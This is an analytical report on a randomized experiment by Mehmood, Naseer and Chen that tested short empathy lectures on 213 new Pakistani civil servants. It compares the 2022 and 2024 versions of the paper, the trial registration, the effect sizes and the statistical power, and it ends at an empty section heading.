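# "Altruism in Governance": a randomized test of empathy training for Pakistani civil servants

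## The officials, the four lectures and the experiment

"Altruism in Governance" is a randomized experiment testing whether adults who already work in government can learn to act more altruistically. Three economists ran it with 213 new civil servants in Pakistan: Sultan Mehmood of the New Economic School in Moscow, Shaheen Naseer, then of the Lahore School of Economics, and Daniel L. Chen of the Toulouse School of Economics. Each official watched one of four short recorded lectures. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) report that a lecture presenting empathy as useful to the official who shows it raised volunteering, pledges to donate blood and giving in experimental games. Neither a lecture on how empathy can grow nor one combining the two messages had a detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

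Earlier field experiments on prosociality, meaning behavior that benefits others or society, mostly involved children and took much longer than this training. One gave elementary-school pupils mentors for a year, and another ran a curriculum of three hours a week through a school year. A recorded lecture of under twenty minutes, followed by an essay and a discussion, would be a far cheaper way to encourage prosociality if it worked on adults.

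The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford published the first version of the paper. The institute, which opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, did research in philosophy, economics and psychology on how people can do the most good from an impartial point of view. Its working paper series was open to outside scholars, and its publication list does not mark any of the three authors as staff or affiliates.

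That first version, *Training Effective Altruism* by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022), is dated July 2022 and is number 7 in the institute's series for that year. The text this report calls the 2022 paper is a longer version with the same authors and title, dated August 2022 and issued by the Toulouse School of Economics that December. The 2024 paper is the version published in the *Journal of Development Economics*. The three versions agree on the outline of the experiment but differ on several dates and procedures.

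### The officials and the Academy

The participants were career civil servants in their first training, although "Altruism in Governance" calls them "deputy ministers" or "junior ministers", which suggests politicians. They had entered through Pakistan's Central Superior Services examination, which requires a bachelor's degree or sixteen years of education. Candidates who pass the written papers face a two-day assessment by a panel of psychiatrists, which includes scenarios about vulnerable citizens, and an interview with senior officials. In this cohort, 14,521 people sat the written examination, 365 passed it and 213 entered the service. All 213 took part in the experiment.

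In their 2022 paper, Mehmood and colleagues report that the officials earn $1,000 a month or more and also receive a house, a car with a driver, a meal allowance and domestic help. In a pilot survey from an earlier year, about 70 percent of officials said they had joined for perks and power rather than public service. The Academy, the institution in Lahore that trains new civil servants, wanted to change that attitude.

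It is less clear how much power the 213 officials held. The 2022 paper describes them as advisers to the president, the prime minister and the cabinet, and also as "Assistant Commissioners", who carry out policy on water, schools and orphanages and can settle disputes as magistrates. The lecturer addressed them as "probationary officers", which seems more accurate, because assistant commissioners belong to the administrative service and the baseline table in the 2024 paper places only about 17 percent of the cohort there. About 22 percent were in federal revenue, 10 percent in the police and 8 percent in the foreign service.

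The Academy's rules do not let outside researchers assign officials at random for on-site training, but COVID-19 kept this cohort in their home cities, and the rules did not cover online teaching. The authors could therefore use a random number generator to assign each official individually to one of four groups: 53 to the utility lecture (empathy benefits the official who shows it), 54 to the malleability lecture (empathy can develop), 53 to the joint lecture (both messages) and 53 to a placebo lecture on macroeconomics.

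The Academy's director emailed every official a personal link, which opened only with that official's email address and allowed no download. The email described the lecture as a mandatory individual assignment and warned that sharing it could lead to disciplinary action. Because of these restrictions, and because the officials were scattered across the country, the lectures' content probably did not spread much between groups. Any spread would have made the groups more alike and the measured effects smaller. Because viewing was compulsory, the results do not come only from people already interested in empathy. According to the 2022 paper, the officials had consented to take part in the study.

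### The four lectures

One economist delivered all four lectures. The lecturer had a doctorate from Erasmus University Rotterdam, held a post at the Lahore School of Economics and researched the performance of civil servants. The appendix to the 2024 paper contains the scripts of the three empathy lectures, which share a welcome and a working definition of empathy as putting yourself in another person's shoes.

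The utility lecture, "Understanding Each Other: Benefits of Empathy", lasts about 18 minutes and opens with a table of large, profitable firms that have high empathy scores. The lecturer asks why companies that exist to make money would bother with empathy, and answers that it helps them make money. The main example is Google, where, according to the lecturer, new employees pass through an "Empathy Lab" and use virtual-reality goggles to see the world as a homeless person does. The lecturer then turns to government and describes a civil servant who had recently died in a plane crash in Karachi. Many admired him for getting things done and for helping junior colleagues in difficulty, and the lecturer suggests that his empathy may have improved his performance.

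The lecturer then turns to research, mainly a study of 436 employees of a large American multinational. Staff under more empathetic managers were happier and sold 20 percent more, and their satisfaction, effort and sales fell when a less empathetic manager arrived. Another study, of 73 bosses, found that those who scored high on a test for psychopathy had the least productive staff. The proposed explanation is that subordinates trust a boss who understands them, so they work harder and find it harder to excuse their own shirking. The lecturer also makes a plainer moral appeal, that many Pakistanis face severe hardship and depend on the decisions of officials. The lecture ends by describing empathy as both the right thing to do and "the most sensible thing to do for your performance as a civil servant".

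The malleability lecture, which lasts about 13 minutes, barely uses the career argument. The lecturer tells stories of people who changed: Umar and Khalid bin al-Walid, who opposed Islam before championing it; Maajid Nawaz, a former Islamist who went on to run a counter-extremism organization; and American white supremacists who later fought for minority rights. The main statistical evidence is a graph showing that empathy scores in the United States fell by about half over thirty years. The lecturer argues that the line would be flat if empathy were fixed, but a falling national average does not show that any one adult can become more empathetic, since the people surveyed also change. The lecturer also cites an experiment in which people who experienced life from a homeless person's perspective became more willing to help, and research in which people who thought empathy could not change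 showed the least empathy. Google and other firms are mentioned again briefly, with the argument that they would be wasting millions on workshops if empathy could not change.

The joint lecture presents the case for utility, then the case for malleability, and ends with both conclusions. To fit both in, the lecturer drops the opening table of firms and the material on shirking and team leadership, but keeps Google, the admired official and the sales study. According to the appendix, the utility and joint lectures both run 17 minutes 53 seconds. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that differences in attention do not explain why the two had different results. This argument does not apply to the malleability lecture, which is five minutes shorter and so differs from the utility lecture in both message and amount of teaching.

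The placebo lecture came from an undergraduate course at the Lahore School of Economics and covered gross domestic product, purchasing power parity and similar basics.

### From the essay to the field trips

After the lecture, each official wrote a short essay on its main lessons. Two weeks later, the whole cohort joined a two-hour live session on Zoom. It began with about ten minutes of discussion (thirty, according to the 2022 paper) in separate rooms, one for each lecture. There, two officials drawn at random named the main messages and gave three examples of how they might apply them at work, so officials did some of the persuading themselves in front of their peers.

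Everyone, including the placebo group, then heard a 50-minute lecture on the importance of emotional intelligence, followed by an hour of games. Since all the officials were taught about this subject, which is close to empathy, the experiment measures only what each short lecture, with its essay and discussion, added to the longer one.

About two months after the lectures, volunteers for a prominent blood bank in Lahore telephoned the officials with an urgent request for blood. The need was real because donations had collapsed during the pandemic. The authors knew the officials' blood groups from a COVID-19 survey and randomized the wording of the call. They assigned 106 officials to hear that the bank needed their own blood group, and 107 to hear only that it needed blood. The callers recorded whether each official agreed to donate and whether he or she would make an appointment. These answers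 don't establish that anyone gave blood.

About three months in, each official received one of two books, assigned by lottery. One was *Mindsight*, a popular book on empathy by Daniel J. Siegel, and the other was *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to statistical methods in economics by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. The officials watched a half-hour video by their book's author and wrote two essays, one summarizing the chapters and one applying the material to their careers. The three best essayists for each book won vouchers worth $150, $100 and $80.

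The remaining measures came from the Academy's own records. On a field trip about four months after the lectures, officials could either visit an orphanage or hear a senior official speak about a government program. On another trip, they could either volunteer to teach for a week in a poor government school or attend another such talk. The 2024 paper places the school trip four months after the lectures in one passage and six months after them in another.

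At about six months, the officials took the Academy's regular assessments. A panel of senior bureaucrats, policymakers and academics graded their teamwork based on their answers to scenarios. In one, the prime minister wants more resources for his security detail while a provincial chief minister wants help with flood relief, and the official must organize a team and decide. A soft-skills test covered negotiation, leadership and cooperation. A research methods test served as a check, because a lecture on empathy should not improve statistical skills.

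### The twelve games

Two of the games measure giving. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another person, who has no say. The player gains nothing by giving, so economists commonly treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. The charity game replaces the other person with UNICEF, which would spend the money on measles vaccine.

In the cooperation game, two players each start with a sum *E* and simultaneously decide how much of it to pass to the other. Any money passed doubles, so a player who passes *t* and whose partner passes *s* ends with *E* − *t* + 2*s*. Both finish with 2*E* if they pass everything and with *E* if they pass nothing, but each player is better off keeping the money whatever the partner does. "Altruism in Governance" counts this game as a measure of perspective-taking, which means working out what another person thinks, wants or will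 do, but a generous player who gave no thought to the partner's reasoning would score just as well.

The coordination game depends more directly on prediction. One option pays both players well, but only if both choose it, while the safe option guarantees something. The guessing game, which Mehmood and colleagues describe in the July 2022 text, depends entirely on prediction. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to half the average. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 25. If the others reason the same way and choose 25, the best guess is 12.5, and so on down toward zero. To win, a player has to judge how many of these steps the others will take.

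In the dice game, a player rolls a six-sided die, reports the result and earns more for a higher report. Honest reports should average about 3.5 over a large group, so an average well above that points to lying, though not to which players lied. The other six games cover competitiveness, patience, perseverance, redistribution, risk and trust. The authors used them to test rival explanations, such as that the utility lecture had made officials more competitive and they gave blood to outdo their peers.

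The 2022 and 2024 papers give conflicting accounts of whether the officials played the games for rewards. According to the 2022 paper, the researchers could not give the officials cash, so they rewarded play with vouchers of $100 to $150 for a luxury department store. In the 2024 paper, they call the games "non-incentivized". This matters most for the dictator and charity games, because giving is evidence of altruism only if the giver gives up something of value.

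### What the authors registered

Researchers register a trial in advance so that readers can check whether the paper reports the outcomes they set out to measure. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2020) registered this experiment with the American Economic Association as *Training Elite Civil Servants in Soft-Skills*, number AEARCTR-0006655. They submitted the entry on 22 October 2020, and it became public on 26 October. The entry lists 31 October as the start of the intervention.

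That start date does not fit the July 2022 text, in which Mehmood and colleagues write that the lectures went out on 10 October with a deadline of 20 October. Elsewhere they place the study in September. If the October dates are right, they registered the trial after the deadline for watching the lectures but before the games and all the later measures. If September is right, the games may also have come before registration. The entry also gives 11 November as the date of ethics approval, marked as expected or pending because of COVID-19, and notes an earlier approval connected with work in February. The later papers cite approval from the Lahore School of Economics.

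The entry lists "Job performance" as the primary outcome, explained as "Quality of civil service", and "Social preference measurements" as the secondary outcome. The planned sample is 200 officials, 50 to a group, and no analysis plan is attached. The entry does not mention blood donation, orphanage visits, teaching or any particular game. It describes the control lecture as "focusing on leadership", but the placebo group's lecture was on macroeconomics. The plan was also to randomize class-wide lectures between emotional intelligence and macroeconomics, whereas the 2024 paper reports a single lecture on emotional intelligence for everyone.

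In the 2024 paper, Mehmood and colleagues call the registration brief and cite advice in favor of moderation in such plans. They write that they registered the design and three broad classes of outcome: social preferences, bureaucratic performance and "thought leadership". The entry mentions all three, but classes this broad left the researchers free to decide later which measures to use and which to put first. Giving in games, registered as a secondary outcome, became the leading result.

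In May 2021 Chen, Mehmood and Naseer renamed the entry *Training Effective Altruism* and added the randomized econometrics book. The change log of the AEA RCT Registry (2023) shows a larger revision on 13 March 2023, when they marked the trial as completed, added outcomes on the officials' spending decisions and an analysis plan, and deleted social preferences from the secondary outcomes. Three minutes later they also removed "Job performance" and the reference to leadership. The October 2020 version is still public, and it is the only one that could have constrained the choice of games and field measures before they had most of their data.

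## The 2022 working paper and its claims about policy

### Singer against Dweck

In the 2022 paper, Mehmood and colleagues present the experiment as a "horse race" between two schools of thought about how to make people more prosocial. The utility lecture represents effective altruism, which they associate with the moral philosopher Peter Singer and define as using evidence and reason to do the most good for yourself and others. The malleability lecture represents the idea that the self can change, which they associate with Carol Dweck, a psychologist known for research on "growth mindsets".

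The lecture scripts mention neither Singer nor Dweck, and the authors put effective altruism in the title of their registration only after the officials had watched the lectures. Their main evidence for the label is that the utility lecture raised pledges in the blood bank's calls only when the caller asked for the official's own blood type. The authors read this as a sign that these officials cared whether their gift would be useful.

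To explain why the malleability lecture had no effect, the authors use a model of self-image by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In its simplest form, the satisfaction a person gets from a prosocial act *a* is

*U*(*a*) = (*v* + *y*)*a* + *μE*(*x* | *a*)

Here *v* is the person's own inclination to help, *y* is the outside reward for helping, *E*(*x* | *a*) is how prosocial the person appears after acting, and *μ* is how much that appearance matters. The utility lecture raises *y* by presenting empathy as something that benefits the person who shows it. The malleability lecture may lower *μ*, because if character can change, a single kind act is weaker evidence of a person's character. In the joint lecture, the two effects could cancel out.

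The evidence for this explanation is weak. In a survey of 199 officials, those who had heard the malleability lecture rated patience, perseverance, redistribution and cooperation as somewhat less important than the placebo group did, but these differences are significant only at the 10 percent level. Their rating of altruism did not detectably change. No rating detectably changed in the joint group either, although the model can explain why the joint lecture failed only if *μ* fell there too.

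### Which text is the working paper?

The Toulouse text differs from the version that the Global Priorities Institute first issued. Mehmood and colleagues report effects on altruism, cooperation, teamwork, volunteering and blood donation in the abstract of the institute's original PDF, dated July 2022. The full abstract, on the institute's original page for the paper, adds effects on honesty and on language in social media but mentions no effect on policy. The Toulouse abstract omits honesty and social media and ends with the claim that officials were "50-100% more likely to choose social policies" a year later and recommended over four times as much additional funding for them.

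The authors had made this claim before July. When Mehmood presented the study at a 2021 meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the New Economic School (NES) announced that trained officials were "twice as likely" to choose social policies. In an abstract for a June 2022 conference session in Toronto, which the organizers cancelled, Mehmood and colleagues gave the same range as in the Toulouse abstract. They also described the training as lasting three months, not one month as in the Toulouse abstract.

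The institute's current page shows the title and abstract of the 2024 paper under the old number, 7-2022. A later PDF on the institute's site also has the 2024 title and framing but keeps the July 2022 cover date. Readers who look up the working paper today may therefore find a text without the policy results, which the authors had dropped by 2024.

### Letters to the finance ministry

The policy results come from letters in which officials asked Pakistan's finance ministry for money to renovate orphanages and schools. Mehmood and colleagues date the letters to September 2021, about twelve months after the training. Officials signed them with their names and positions, and would have had to carry out the projects they recommended. The data came from the ministry, and Mehmood and colleagues state that the officials had already graduated from the Academy. If so, the officials had little reason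 to write letters to please the researchers or their teachers.

The table gives the results for 201 of the 213 officials, adjusted for their background and entry scores. The last two columns add the estimated effect to the placebo average. The dollar figures use the 2021 exchange rate of $6.40 per 1,000 rupees.

| Outcome | Placebo group | Added by utility lecture | Implied utility group | Multiple of placebo |
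|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a letter about orphanages | 4.1% | 30.6 points | 34.7% | 8.5 |
| Sent a letter about schools | 16.3% | 38.6 points | 54.9% | 3.4 |
| Average funds recommended, orphanages | 18,367 rupees ($118) | 72,708 rupees ($465) | 91,075 rupees ($583) | 5.0 |
| Average funds recommended, schools | 8,367 rupees ($54) | 78,101 rupees ($500) | 86,468 rupees ($553) | 10.3 |

The abstract understates the paper's results on letters, possibly because its wording comes from an earlier analysis. If officials were 50 to 100 percent more likely to write, as stated there, they would have had a 6 to 8 percent chance of sending an orphanage letter and a 24 to 33 percent chance of sending a school letter. The estimates are about 35 and 55 percent. The claim about funding fits the figures better, since the added amounts are about four and nine times the placebo averages.

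The multiples are large partly because the placebo group wrote so few letters. Its percentages correspond to two orphanage letters and eight school letters from 49 officials. An average of 18,367 rupees across 49 people totals 900,000, so the two orphanage requests averaged about 450,000 rupees, or $2,900. By the same calculation, orphanage requests in the utility group averaged roughly 260,000 rupees. The extra money requested for orphanages seems to come from more officials writing, not from larger requests.

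The sums are also small for government spending. The average increase of $465 for orphanages is less than half of an official's monthly salary. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about $80 to $850. These sums are only recommendations, and the paper does not report whether the ministry approved any of the money.

When the authors combine letters and funds into one index, the utility lecture raises it by about 1.75 SD. This is the largest effect in their summary and nearly twice the effect on giving in the games, which the officials played within weeks of the lecture. It would be surprising for a short training to have its greatest effect a year later. The estimate is so large partly because the authors divide the difference by the spread of outcomes in the placebo group, which is very small when only two of 49 people write a letter.

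The date of the letters is a more serious problem. The authors describe the requests as part of a spending review held each April, before the federal budget, but they date the letters to September. The letters can't come from the April 2022 review, because Mehmood had already presented the results in 2021. If they came from the April 2021 review, the officials wrote them about six months after the lectures, while still in training, so the argument that the officials were beyond the Academy's influence fails.

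The difference in letters is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The funding estimates are weaker, at about two and a half times their standard errors. For other outcomes, the authors reshuffled the group assignments by computer to see how often chance would produce such a result, and corrected for the number of tests they had run. They reported neither check for the letters or the funds.

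### Guessing, ratings and social media

In the guessing game, 8.5 percent of the placebo group made the winning guess. The utility lecture raised that rate by 11.6 percentage points, to about 20 percent. This fits the idea that the lecture improved perspective-taking, but the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.047 before any correction for multiple tests). The utility group also did not do significantly better than the malleability or joint groups, so the game does not show that the message about usefulness caused the increase.

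"Altruism in Governance" reports an effect on guessing of 0.6 SD, about twice the effect of a year-long school curriculum on a different test of perspective-taking. The 0.6 figure seems to come from a mistake in the appendix. In the table of standardized results, the *p*-values for the guessing game match those for the cooperation game in the main table, and vice versa, so the two columns appear to have been swapped. With the columns corrected, the effect on guessing is about 0.37 SD, and most of the advantage over the school curriculum disappears.

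Six months after the training, officials also rated the importance of emotional intelligence in policymaking on a five-point scale. The utility lecture raised this rating by 0.84 SD, or about one point. This effect is large, but the question is close to what the lecture taught. Officials may have given the answer they thought was expected. The malleability lecture also promoted empathy but had no significant effect on the rating, which counts somewhat against that explanation. In the separate survey of traits, the utility lecture barely changed the rated importance of altruism.

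The social media results come from a smaller group, the 98 officials whom the researchers matched to Facebook accounts. Of these, 20 had heard the utility lecture, 30 the malleability lecture, 20 the joint lecture and 28 the placebo lecture. The researchers compared how often the officials wrote "we" rather than "I", and "us" rather than "them", in posts up to five months after the training. The utility group's share of "we" was 21 points higher than the placebo group's, and its share of "us" was 44 points higher.

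Only the result for "us" and "them" is statistically significant, and it uses 53 officials, compared with 68 for "we" and "I". If the missing officials were spread evenly across the groups, the "us" and "them" result depends on about 11 people from the utility group. The Academy had told officials not to use social media, so those who kept posting may not be typical of the cohort.

### The book lottery

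The working paper's explanation for the policy letters depends on the two books that officials studied after the lectures. Each official first chose between *Mindsight*, the book on empathy, and *Mastering 'Metrics*, the book on econometrics, and this choice set their odds in a lottery for the books. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021), a separate paper on the same lottery, reports those odds. An official who chose *Mindsight* had an 85 percent chance of receiving it, while one who chose *Mastering 'Metrics* had a 60 percent chance of receiving that book and a 40 percent chance of receiving *Mindsight*.

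A random draw then decided which book each official received. People who want to read about empathy probably differ from people who don't, so simply comparing the two sets of readers would mix the effect of the book with those differences. The draw avoids this problem because, among officials who made the same choice, only chance determined who got which book. The choices are also informative, since the utility lecture raised the share choosing *Mindsight* by about 23 points, from 46 percent in the placebo group.

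In the 2022 paper, Mehmood and colleagues test whether the lecture's effect on letters depended on the book. Among officials who had heard the utility lecture and chosen the same book, those who received *Mindsight* were about 47 points more likely to write about orphanages than those who received *Mastering 'Metrics*. For schools, the difference was about 81 points. Among officials who both chose and received the econometrics book, the utility lecture did not increase letters, with estimated declines of 7 points for orphanages and 25 points for schools.

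The authors conclude that the utility lecture made officials want to learn more about empathy, and that satisfying this demand led them to support social policies. But the increase in demand was too small to explain most of the effect. The lecture led 23 more officials in every hundred to choose *Mindsight*. Choosing the book raised the chance of getting it from 40 to 85 percent, so only about 10 more would receive it. Even with the large book effects above, that would explain about 5 points of the 31-point effect on orphanage letters and 8 points of the 39-point effect on school letters. The rest would have to come from the utility lecture changing how officials responded to the same book.

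The comparison also involves very few people. The authors do not report how many officials were in each combination of lecture, choice and book, but the odds allow an estimate. Of the 53 officials in the utility group, about 36 would have chosen *Mindsight*, and 31 of them would have received it. Of the 17 who chose the other book, about 7 would have received *Mindsight*. The result therefore depends on the remaining 15 or so officials, who heard the utility lecture but did not get the empathy book, and a few more or fewer letters would change it considerably.

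The same analysis has another odd result. Among officials who had heard the malleability lecture, receiving *Mindsight* reduced orphanage letters by about 30 points. The authors write in the main text that the book did not affect this group, but acknowledge in a footnote that the combination seems to have had a negative effect. They suggest that the lecture made empathy seem less valuable. With groups this small, the result could also be noise.

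### One cohort, two experiments

*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* is a study of the same 213 officials. Their average income before joining the service was 34,258.26 rupees, which is also the average for the four lecture groups combined in the 2022 paper. The average mathematics and written examination scores match too. Both studies use the same book lottery, field trips, and tests of teamwork and research methods.

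The two studies differ in which book counts as the treatment. In the econometrics study, Mehmood and colleagues treat *Mastering 'Metrics* as the training and *Mindsight* as a placebo, describing the latter as a "self-help book" about developing a positive outlook on life. The 2022 paper presents *Mindsight* as a book on cultivating empathy and uses *Mastering 'Metrics* as the placebo. In the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the economist Markus Goldstein also describes *Mindsight* as a self-help book and does not mention the empathy lectures.

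Running two randomized experiments on the same people is legitimate and can show how two kinds of training interact. But neither book was a neutral comparison, since each came with its own essays, prizes and author's lecture. The econometrics book raised scores on the research methods test by 0.8 SD. It also changed how officials responded to evidence. After reading about a trial of deworming treatment for schoolchildren, those trained in econometrics became about twice as likely to choose a deworming program over computer labs.

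In the 2022 paper's policy results, officials "without the empathy book" had taken a course in econometrics, so the lottery cannot separate a benefit of *Mindsight* from a discouraging effect of *Mastering 'Metrics*. The letters also don't show the effect of the utility lecture alone, because the Academy assigned every official one of the two courses afterward.

The letters also appear in both studies. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, the registration of the econometrics experiment, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) list requests for orphanage and school renovations as "placebo policies", which they expect the training not to affect. They submitted the registration in December 2022, long after the letters were written. It became public on 13 December, the date the Toulouse series gives for the paper that attributes those requests to the empathy book.

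The two positions are not strictly contradictory. In the 2022 paper's estimates, *Mindsight* greatly increased letters in the utility group but reduced them in some of the others. Its average effect across all four lecture groups, compared with *Mastering 'Metrics*, is only about 2 points for orphanages and 4 points for schools. If the 2022 paper is right, the econometrics study could therefore still find no overall effect, but these letters would be a poor placebo outcome, because the comparison book strongly affects them in a quarter of the sample.

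The overlap is less of a problem for the field trips. Officials who received *Mastering 'Metrics* were about as likely to visit the orphanage or volunteer in a school as those who received *Mindsight*, so the utility group's greater interest in the empathy book probably doesn't explain why more of its members volunteered.

The registration also lists a third kind of request to the finance ministry, for deworming. Mehmood and colleagues mention deworming in a note to their analysis of the book lottery, but report results only for orphanages and schools. Because deworming is also a social policy, the results for those requests would help show whether the utility lecture increased support for social programs in general. Neither paper gives the number of officials and letters for each of the eight combinations of lecture and book, which would also be useful.

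## The 2024 published paper and the strength of its evidence

The 2024 paper leaves out the letters to the finance ministry, so its evidence comes from the games, the blood bank's calls, the field trips and the Academy's assessments. For each outcome, the table gives the placebo group's average and the amount the utility lecture added, adjusted for the officials' backgrounds and entry scores. The 2024 figures come from the May 2024 manuscript by Mehmood and colleagues, whose abstract matches the one published in the journal on 31 May.

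| Outcome | Placebo average | Added, 2022 paper | Added, 2024 paper (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game (0 to 1) | 0.498 | 0.061 | 0.060 (0.022) |
| Gift to UNICEF | 0.604 | 0.215 | 0.203 (0.095) |
| Cooperation game (0 to 1) | 0.535 | 0.136 | 0.138 (0.050) |
| Coordination game (0 to 1) | 0.849 | 0.065 | 0.072 (0.037) |
| Agreed to give blood | 0.192 | 0.263 | 0.213 (0.099) |
| Made an appointment to give blood | 0.154 | 0.284 | 0.261 (0.095) |
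| Chose the orphanage visit | 0.264 | 0.217 | 0.494 (0.094) |
| Volunteered to teach | 0.358 | 0.226 | 0.236 (0.103) |
| Teamwork assessment | – | 0.62 SD | 0.48 SD (0.20) |
| Soft-skills test | – | 0.116 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.55 SD (0.25) |
| Research methods test | – | 0.11 SD | 0.12 SD (0.21) |

In the dictator game, the placebo group averaged almost exactly 0.5, and the utility lecture raised the average to about 0.56. If the score is the share of money given, some officials gave away more than they kept. The gift to UNICEF appears to be a yes-or-no choice, because its spread matches that of a two-valued outcome. If so, about 60 percent of the placebo group gave, and the lecture raised that share by 20 percentage points.

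"Altruism in Governance" also reports that the utility group lied less in the dice game, with an average report very close to the 3.5 expected from honest reporting. The paper shows this result only in charts, and it is weaker than it looks. Even if all 53 members of a group report honestly, luck alone can put their average anywhere from about 3.0 to 4.0. A group average near 3.5 is therefore compatible with some lying, and part of any gap between two groups may be due to chance.

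Scores on the research methods test barely changed, as the authors expected. This counts against the idea that the utility group simply contained more able or more diligent officials.

Neither the malleability lecture nor the joint lecture had a statistically significant effect on any outcome in the table, but these null results are imprecise. For agreeing to give blood, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of 18 for the malleability lecture, and extends to a rise of 27 for the joint lecture. The joint lecture could therefore have worked as well as the utility lecture on this outcome, and in a direct comparison in the appendix the two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.17 without background adjustments). The utility lecture clearly outperformed both others in the dictator, charity and cooperation games.

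### The blood bank's calls

In the placebo group, 10 of the 52 officials who gave the blood bank a definite answer agreed to donate, and 8 made an appointment. The utility lecture roughly doubled the share who agreed. The abstract's claim that "blood donations doubled" is based on these pledges rather than on actual donations.

In the 2024 estimates, the utility lecture's effect on agreeing to donate depended on which of the two requests the official heard:

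- general request: −0.03, or a fall of 3 points
- own blood type named: −0.03 + 0.53 = 0.50, or a rise of 50 points.

The second figure compares utility and placebo officials who heard their own type named. There were only about 26 people in each combination of lecture and request, so 50 points is about 13 officials. The 53-point difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 12 to 94 points. The estimate also depends on the method of adjusting for background. It is 62 points with no adjustment and 36 points with a machine-learning adjustment. It was 40 points in the 2022 paper.

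Mehmood and colleagues go too far in concluding that these officials were willing to give blood only if the bank asked for their exact type. The estimate for the general request is compatible with a rise of up to 21 points, the same as the lecture's overall effect. For appointments, the lecture added about 12 points after a general request and 42 after a specific one. That difference is not significant in the main 2024 table, though it was significant in 2022. The evidence that the lecture raised pledges is better than the evidence that it did so only for specific requests.

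### What changed between the versions

Most estimates changed little between 2022 and 2024, but the effect on orphanage visits more than doubled, from 22 percentage points to 49. Both papers use 213 officials and report the same placebo average. The 2022 estimate implies that about 25 of the 53 officials in the utility group chose the orphanage, compared with about 40 under the 2024 estimate.

The text of the 2024 manuscript still gives the effect as "about 20 percentage points" and as an 80 percent increase, which fits the old estimate. The *p*-values comparing the lectures, printed under the 2024 estimates, are also unchanged from 2022 and cannot be right for the new figure. With an effect of 49 points for the utility lecture and 2 for the joint lecture, the difference would be far more significant than the printed *p* = 0.087, and the appendix gives values near zero. The appendix uses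 the larger effect throughout, so a typing error in one table does not explain the change in the estimate, which the authors do not mention.

The difference between the two estimates matters because 49 points is by far the strongest result in the 2024 paper, at more than five times its standard error, while the 2022 estimate was only a little over twice its standard error. Mehmood and colleagues promised in the 2022 paper to release the anonymized data and code in a public repository before publication. The attendance records for this field trip would show which figure is correct.

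The teamwork estimate also fell, from 0.62 SD to 0.48 SD, as the number of officials in the analysis rose from 199 to 213. "Altruism in Governance" does not explain where the 14 additional scores came from.

The 2024 paper omits several results: the policy letters, the guessing game, the social media posts and the ratings of emotional intelligence. According to the manuscript, it covers two of the three registered classes of outcome, social preferences and bureaucratic performance, and leaves out the third, "thought leadership". That could explain why the social media results are missing, since the 2022 paper introduced them with a remark about thought leaders. It does not explain the absence of the letters, which were part of the officials' work, or of the guessing game, which the officials played in the same session as the other games.

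The 2024 paper also leaves unclear whether the games carried rewards. It calls them "non-incentivized" but describes officials as able to give to UNICEF only by giving up money themselves. If officials had nothing to gain or lose in the games, the field results are the main evidence that the lecture made anyone more willing to give something up.

### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

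An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power with a 5 percent significance threshold, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. For two groups of 53, before any adjustment for background, the smallest effect that meets this standard is

2.8 × √(2/53) ≈ 0.54 SD.

The 2022 paper gives the figure as 0.27 SD and describes its effects as about twice as large. By the formula above, detecting 0.27 SD would take about 215 people in each group, and the whole cohort was roughly that size.

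"Altruism in Governance" puts the experiment's smallest detectable effects at 0.2 to 0.8 SD, with the teamwork assessment at the low end. That placement is hard to reconcile with the paper's own standard error for teamwork of 0.20 SD, which implies a smallest detectable effect of about 0.56 SD (2.8 times the standard error). Elsewhere in its appendix, the paper applies the same rule to altruism and gets 0.50 SD, just under the estimated effect of 0.52 SD. The experiment was therefore barely large enough to detect the effects it found.

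Low power makes an experiment more likely to miss real effects and to exaggerate those it detects. With 53 people in each group, an estimate has to reach about 0.38 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, the experiment would detect it less than a fifth of the time, and any significant positive estimate would be at least about 1.9 times the true effect.

Mehmood and colleagues examine this problem with a method from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. The researcher assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the experiment many times, keeps only the statistically significant results and calculates how much larger they are, on average, than the assumed effect. Mehmood and colleagues report an exaggeration ratio of about 1.2, which they interpret to mean that their estimates are at most 20 percent too large.

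That ratio assumes that the true effect is exactly as large as the estimate, which is the point in question. It is also an average, so it sets no upper limit. The authors' own table shows how quickly the ratio grows under other assumptions:

| Assumed true effect, as a share of the estimate | Dictator game | Gift to UNICEF | Agreeing to give blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
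| 50% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The true effect could plausibly be half the estimate or less. In the 2022 paper, a year of mentoring raised children's altruism by an estimated 0.2 SD. It would be surprising if an 18-minute lecture, an essay and a short discussion raised adults' altruism by more than twice that. The same analysis gives more reason to trust the direction of the effects. Even if the true effects were half as large as estimated, a significant result would have the wrong sign less than 1 percent of the time.

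### One effect, several sizes

The size of the effect on giving also depends on how "Altruism in Governance" expresses it. The main text reports that the utility lecture raised altruism in the two giving games by about 0.3 to 0.5 SD, and the abstract reports "at least" 0.4 SD. An appendix table lists 1.39 SD for the dictator game alone.

Both figures describe the same six-point rise. The smaller one is that rise divided by the spread of scores across the whole cohort, which is about 0.12. The larger one is the rise divided by the spread in the placebo group, which is only about 0.04. Nearly everyone in that group scored close to half, so the spread is narrow and even a small rise looks enormous when divided by it.

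The larger figure is also included in the paper's summary index of altruism, which averages the dictator and charity games and shows an effect of 0.91 SD. Readers who compare that index with other studies would greatly overestimate the lecture's effect. The raw six points are easier to interpret. The abstract's "at least" also slightly overstates the results, since the effect on gifts to UNICEF is 0.36 SD before adjustment for background.

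### Thirty-six tests

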